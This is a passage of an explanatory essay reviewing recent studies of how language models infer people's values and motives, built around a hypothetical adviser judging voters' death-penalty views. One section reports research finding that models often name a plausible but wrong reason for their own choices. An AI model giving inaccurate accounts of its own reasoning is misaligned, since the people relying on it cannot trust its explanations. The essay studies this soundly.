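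These answers were not strictly wrong, because the user's choices fitted both explanations and there was no real person to ask. Some people do care more about whether a tool adapts than about the principle it serves. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to expect a model to follow the value, so they also told the models explicitly to do so. This should have removed the ambiguity, but the average rose only to 33%. When they instead told models which values the options expressed, the models could match them accurately, so the difficulty seems to be working out the value from a set of choices.

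Ann and Ben's voting records pose much the same problem, since two explanations fit equally well until a new case distinguishes them. But the benchmark changes the features of the options, whereas the friend's question to Ben changes a fact about the world. A model could learn that Ann cares more about preventing murder than about harsh sentences and still not know how strongly she believes that executions prevent murder. A model could also fail the benchmark and still do well with Ben, because he gives reasons and the benchmark's users never do. If the patient had said that she liked doctors who explained things, her assistant would have had much less to guess.

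### The same judgment for different reasons

A model can agree with people about whether an act was right but disagree about why someone did it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, September 2026) compared five models with two groups of people, of 125 and 742. The models and people judged a doctor who knew about fraudulent billing and either kept quiet or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They rated from 1 to 6 the doctor's character and several possible motives, including duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility.

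The models ranked the doctor's character much as people did across the four versions of the story, but they rated the doctor's motives differently. Compared with a doctor who kept quiet, people thought one who reported the fraud was somewhat more hostile and no more eager to help others. Every model rated the doctor who reported it as more eager to help, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. People who suspected the doctor of hostility also tended to think worse of the doctor's character, but this connection was weaker in four of the five models.

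The doctor is fictional, so there were no real motives for people or models to be right about, and the study shows only that the models read the story more charitably than people did. If they read real people the same way, an adviser might accept too readily that Ben favours executions to save lives, and overlook the possibility that he is angry. The adviser could still predict his next vote correctly, so checking its predictions against his votes would not reveal the mistake.

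*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026) reached a similar conclusion using 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as the majority of human judges in 88% to 89% of the cases. But the models and judges often picked different principles, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises, as the basis for their verdicts.

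People also disagree with one another about principles, so these figures need a human baseline. In everyday moral cases, the overlap between two human judges averaged 0.42, on a scale where 1 means identical choices, and the overlap between a human and a model averaged 0.35. An adviser built on a leading model would therefore pick principles that differ from Ben's about as often as a human stranger's would. The overlap among the three leading models was higher, at 0.69, so developers who checked the adviser for errors by consulting the other two could become overconfident.

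### Models' reasons for their own choices

An adviser might tell Ben, "I think you mainly care about what murderers deserve, because of what you said about the courts." The adviser is giving a reason for its own conclusion, and Ben will want to know whether his remark about the courts influenced that conclusion.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this with simpler decisions. They asked four families of models to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each drug, for example, had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. Freedman and Toni used hundreds of these choices to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute. The contribution of an attribute to a new choice is then:

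*contribution = weight × difference between the two options*

To take invented numbers, suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, which adds 2 to its score, and drug B is two levels better on safety, which adds 3. If the drugs are otherwise equal, the model should choose B because of safety. If it chose B but named efficacy as the reason, the stated reason would be wrong.

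The estimated weights predicted 80% of the models' new choices. The models named the attribute with the largest contribution 61% of the time, ranging from 37% to 85% depending on the model and the type of decision. Naming one of the four attributes at random would match about a quarter of the time. So the models' reasons were informative but often wrong, at least if the estimated weights were right. The wrong reasons were usually plausible, since the models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging.

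Researchers can test a model's reasons in a way that nobody can test Ben's, by giving it the same choice in a fresh conversation with one attribute removed. The new conversation doesn't include the model's earlier answer, so that answer can't influence the new one. Freedman and Toni did this for some of their cases and found the same general pattern. The developers of Ben's adviser could run the same test by deleting his remark about the courts and checking whether the adviser reached a different conclusion about him.

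Models' general statements about what they value are harder to compare with their choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to make choices in detailed dilemmas. When a model had to pick a side every time, the ranking of values from its abstract answers often had little in common with the ranking from its choices in the dilemmas. When models could answer "depends" to the abstract questions only, the rankings matched better, and in one case the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below, because many models then picked a side too rarely to produce a good ranking.

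The questions therefore partly caused the apparent gap between what the models said and what they did. An adviser could make the same mistake with a person by insisting on a yes or no to "Would you favour it anyway?" Someone who thinks it depends would have to choose one, and the adviser would record a disposition that the person may not have.

### Crossing reasons with dispositions

A model can predict a person's opinions better by using reasons the person never gave. In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (2025), Joshi, Ren and colleagues gave models a few of a person's opinions and asked them to predict others. They then had a model invent an explanation for each known opinion, based for example on the person's likely experiences or personality. Adding the invented explanations improved the predictions, and in a small trial they worked nearly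 as well as explanations people had written themselves.

Joshi and colleagues used models that are now old, GPT-4 and a small one from Mistral, and they acknowledge that the invented explanations may not be anyone's true reasons. Their result is a reason for caution about all tests that score predictions, because a model that predicts Ben's opinions well may have identified what they depend on, or may only have produced an explanation that fits people like him.

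None of these studies tests whether a model can distinguish people whose values depend on the reasons they give from people whose values don't. HugAgent came close. It asked the same people how much various reasons mattered to them and how their views would change if various things were true, but it scored the two kinds of answer without comparing them. Its data have been released, so someone could look for participants who said that privacy mattered a great deal to their view of cameras, and check whether their support rose when they supposed that the police kept the footage for only two days. Participants whose support didn't change would be a little like Ben.

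A proper test would include four kinds of people, and Faye and Gus are examples of two of them. Both say that they favour the death penalty because murderers deserve to die. If they learned that it deterred nobody, Gus would still favour it but Faye would give it up, perhaps because "they deserve it" was just the first reason that came to mind.

| | Gives up the death penalty if it deters nobody | Keeps it |
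|---|---|---|
| **Says it deters murder** | Ann | Ben |
| **Gives another reason** | Faye | Gus |

A model that predicted from stated reasons alone would be right about Ann and Gus and wrong about Ben and Faye. A model that always predicted no change would be right about Ben and Gus. Only a model that identified what each person's support depended on could be reliably right about all four.

The researchers would have to report the results for each group separately, because an overall score could be misleading. In Gallup's 1991 polls, 69 of every 100 supporters said they would keep their view without deterrence, and 13 in 100 gave deterrence as a reason. If those 69 were right about themselves and the other 31 would have changed their view, a model that always predicted "no change" would score 69% without using any information about individuals. A model that predicted a change only for people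 who cited deterrence would score 82% if all of them would change, like Ann, but only 56% if none would, like Ben.

To place people in the table, researchers could first interview supporters of the death penalty about their reasons, before raising any hypotheticals, and record how strongly they favoured it and how confident they were that it deterred murder. A randomly chosen half would then read evidence against deterrence, while the other half read something unrelated. A few weeks later, the researchers would measure belief and support again. The models would see only the first interview and would have to predict the final level of support with and without the evidence.

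The second group is necessary because people's answers drift even without the evidence. If Ann's support fell by a point, she might have been responding to the evidence or just been in a different mood. Even with a comparison group, researchers could not be certain which box any one person belonged in, since they would never see the same person both with and without the evidence, but they could be more confident about averages. If a model picked out 100 people whose support was likely to depend on deterrence, the evidence should reduce support more among them than among the people it had not picked. This should be true both among those who had cited deterrence and among those who had not.

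If 13% of supporters cite deterrence, the researchers would have to interview about 770 supporters to find 100 who do. They would also have to allow for people like Cara, who would look like Ben if she read only evidence against deterrence, so a third group could read evidence against both deterrence and the cost savings.

The participants should also predict their own reactions at the end of the first interview. If the models' predictions were no more accurate than the participants' own, an adviser might as well ask Ben and believe his answer. If the models' predictions were more accurate, the adviser would have a reason to doubt Ben when he says he would keep his view anyway.

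The researchers could also use the interviews and the later changes in support from the same experiment to estimate the numbers that Ben's adviser has had to invent, such as how often people cite deterrence when their support does not depend on it.
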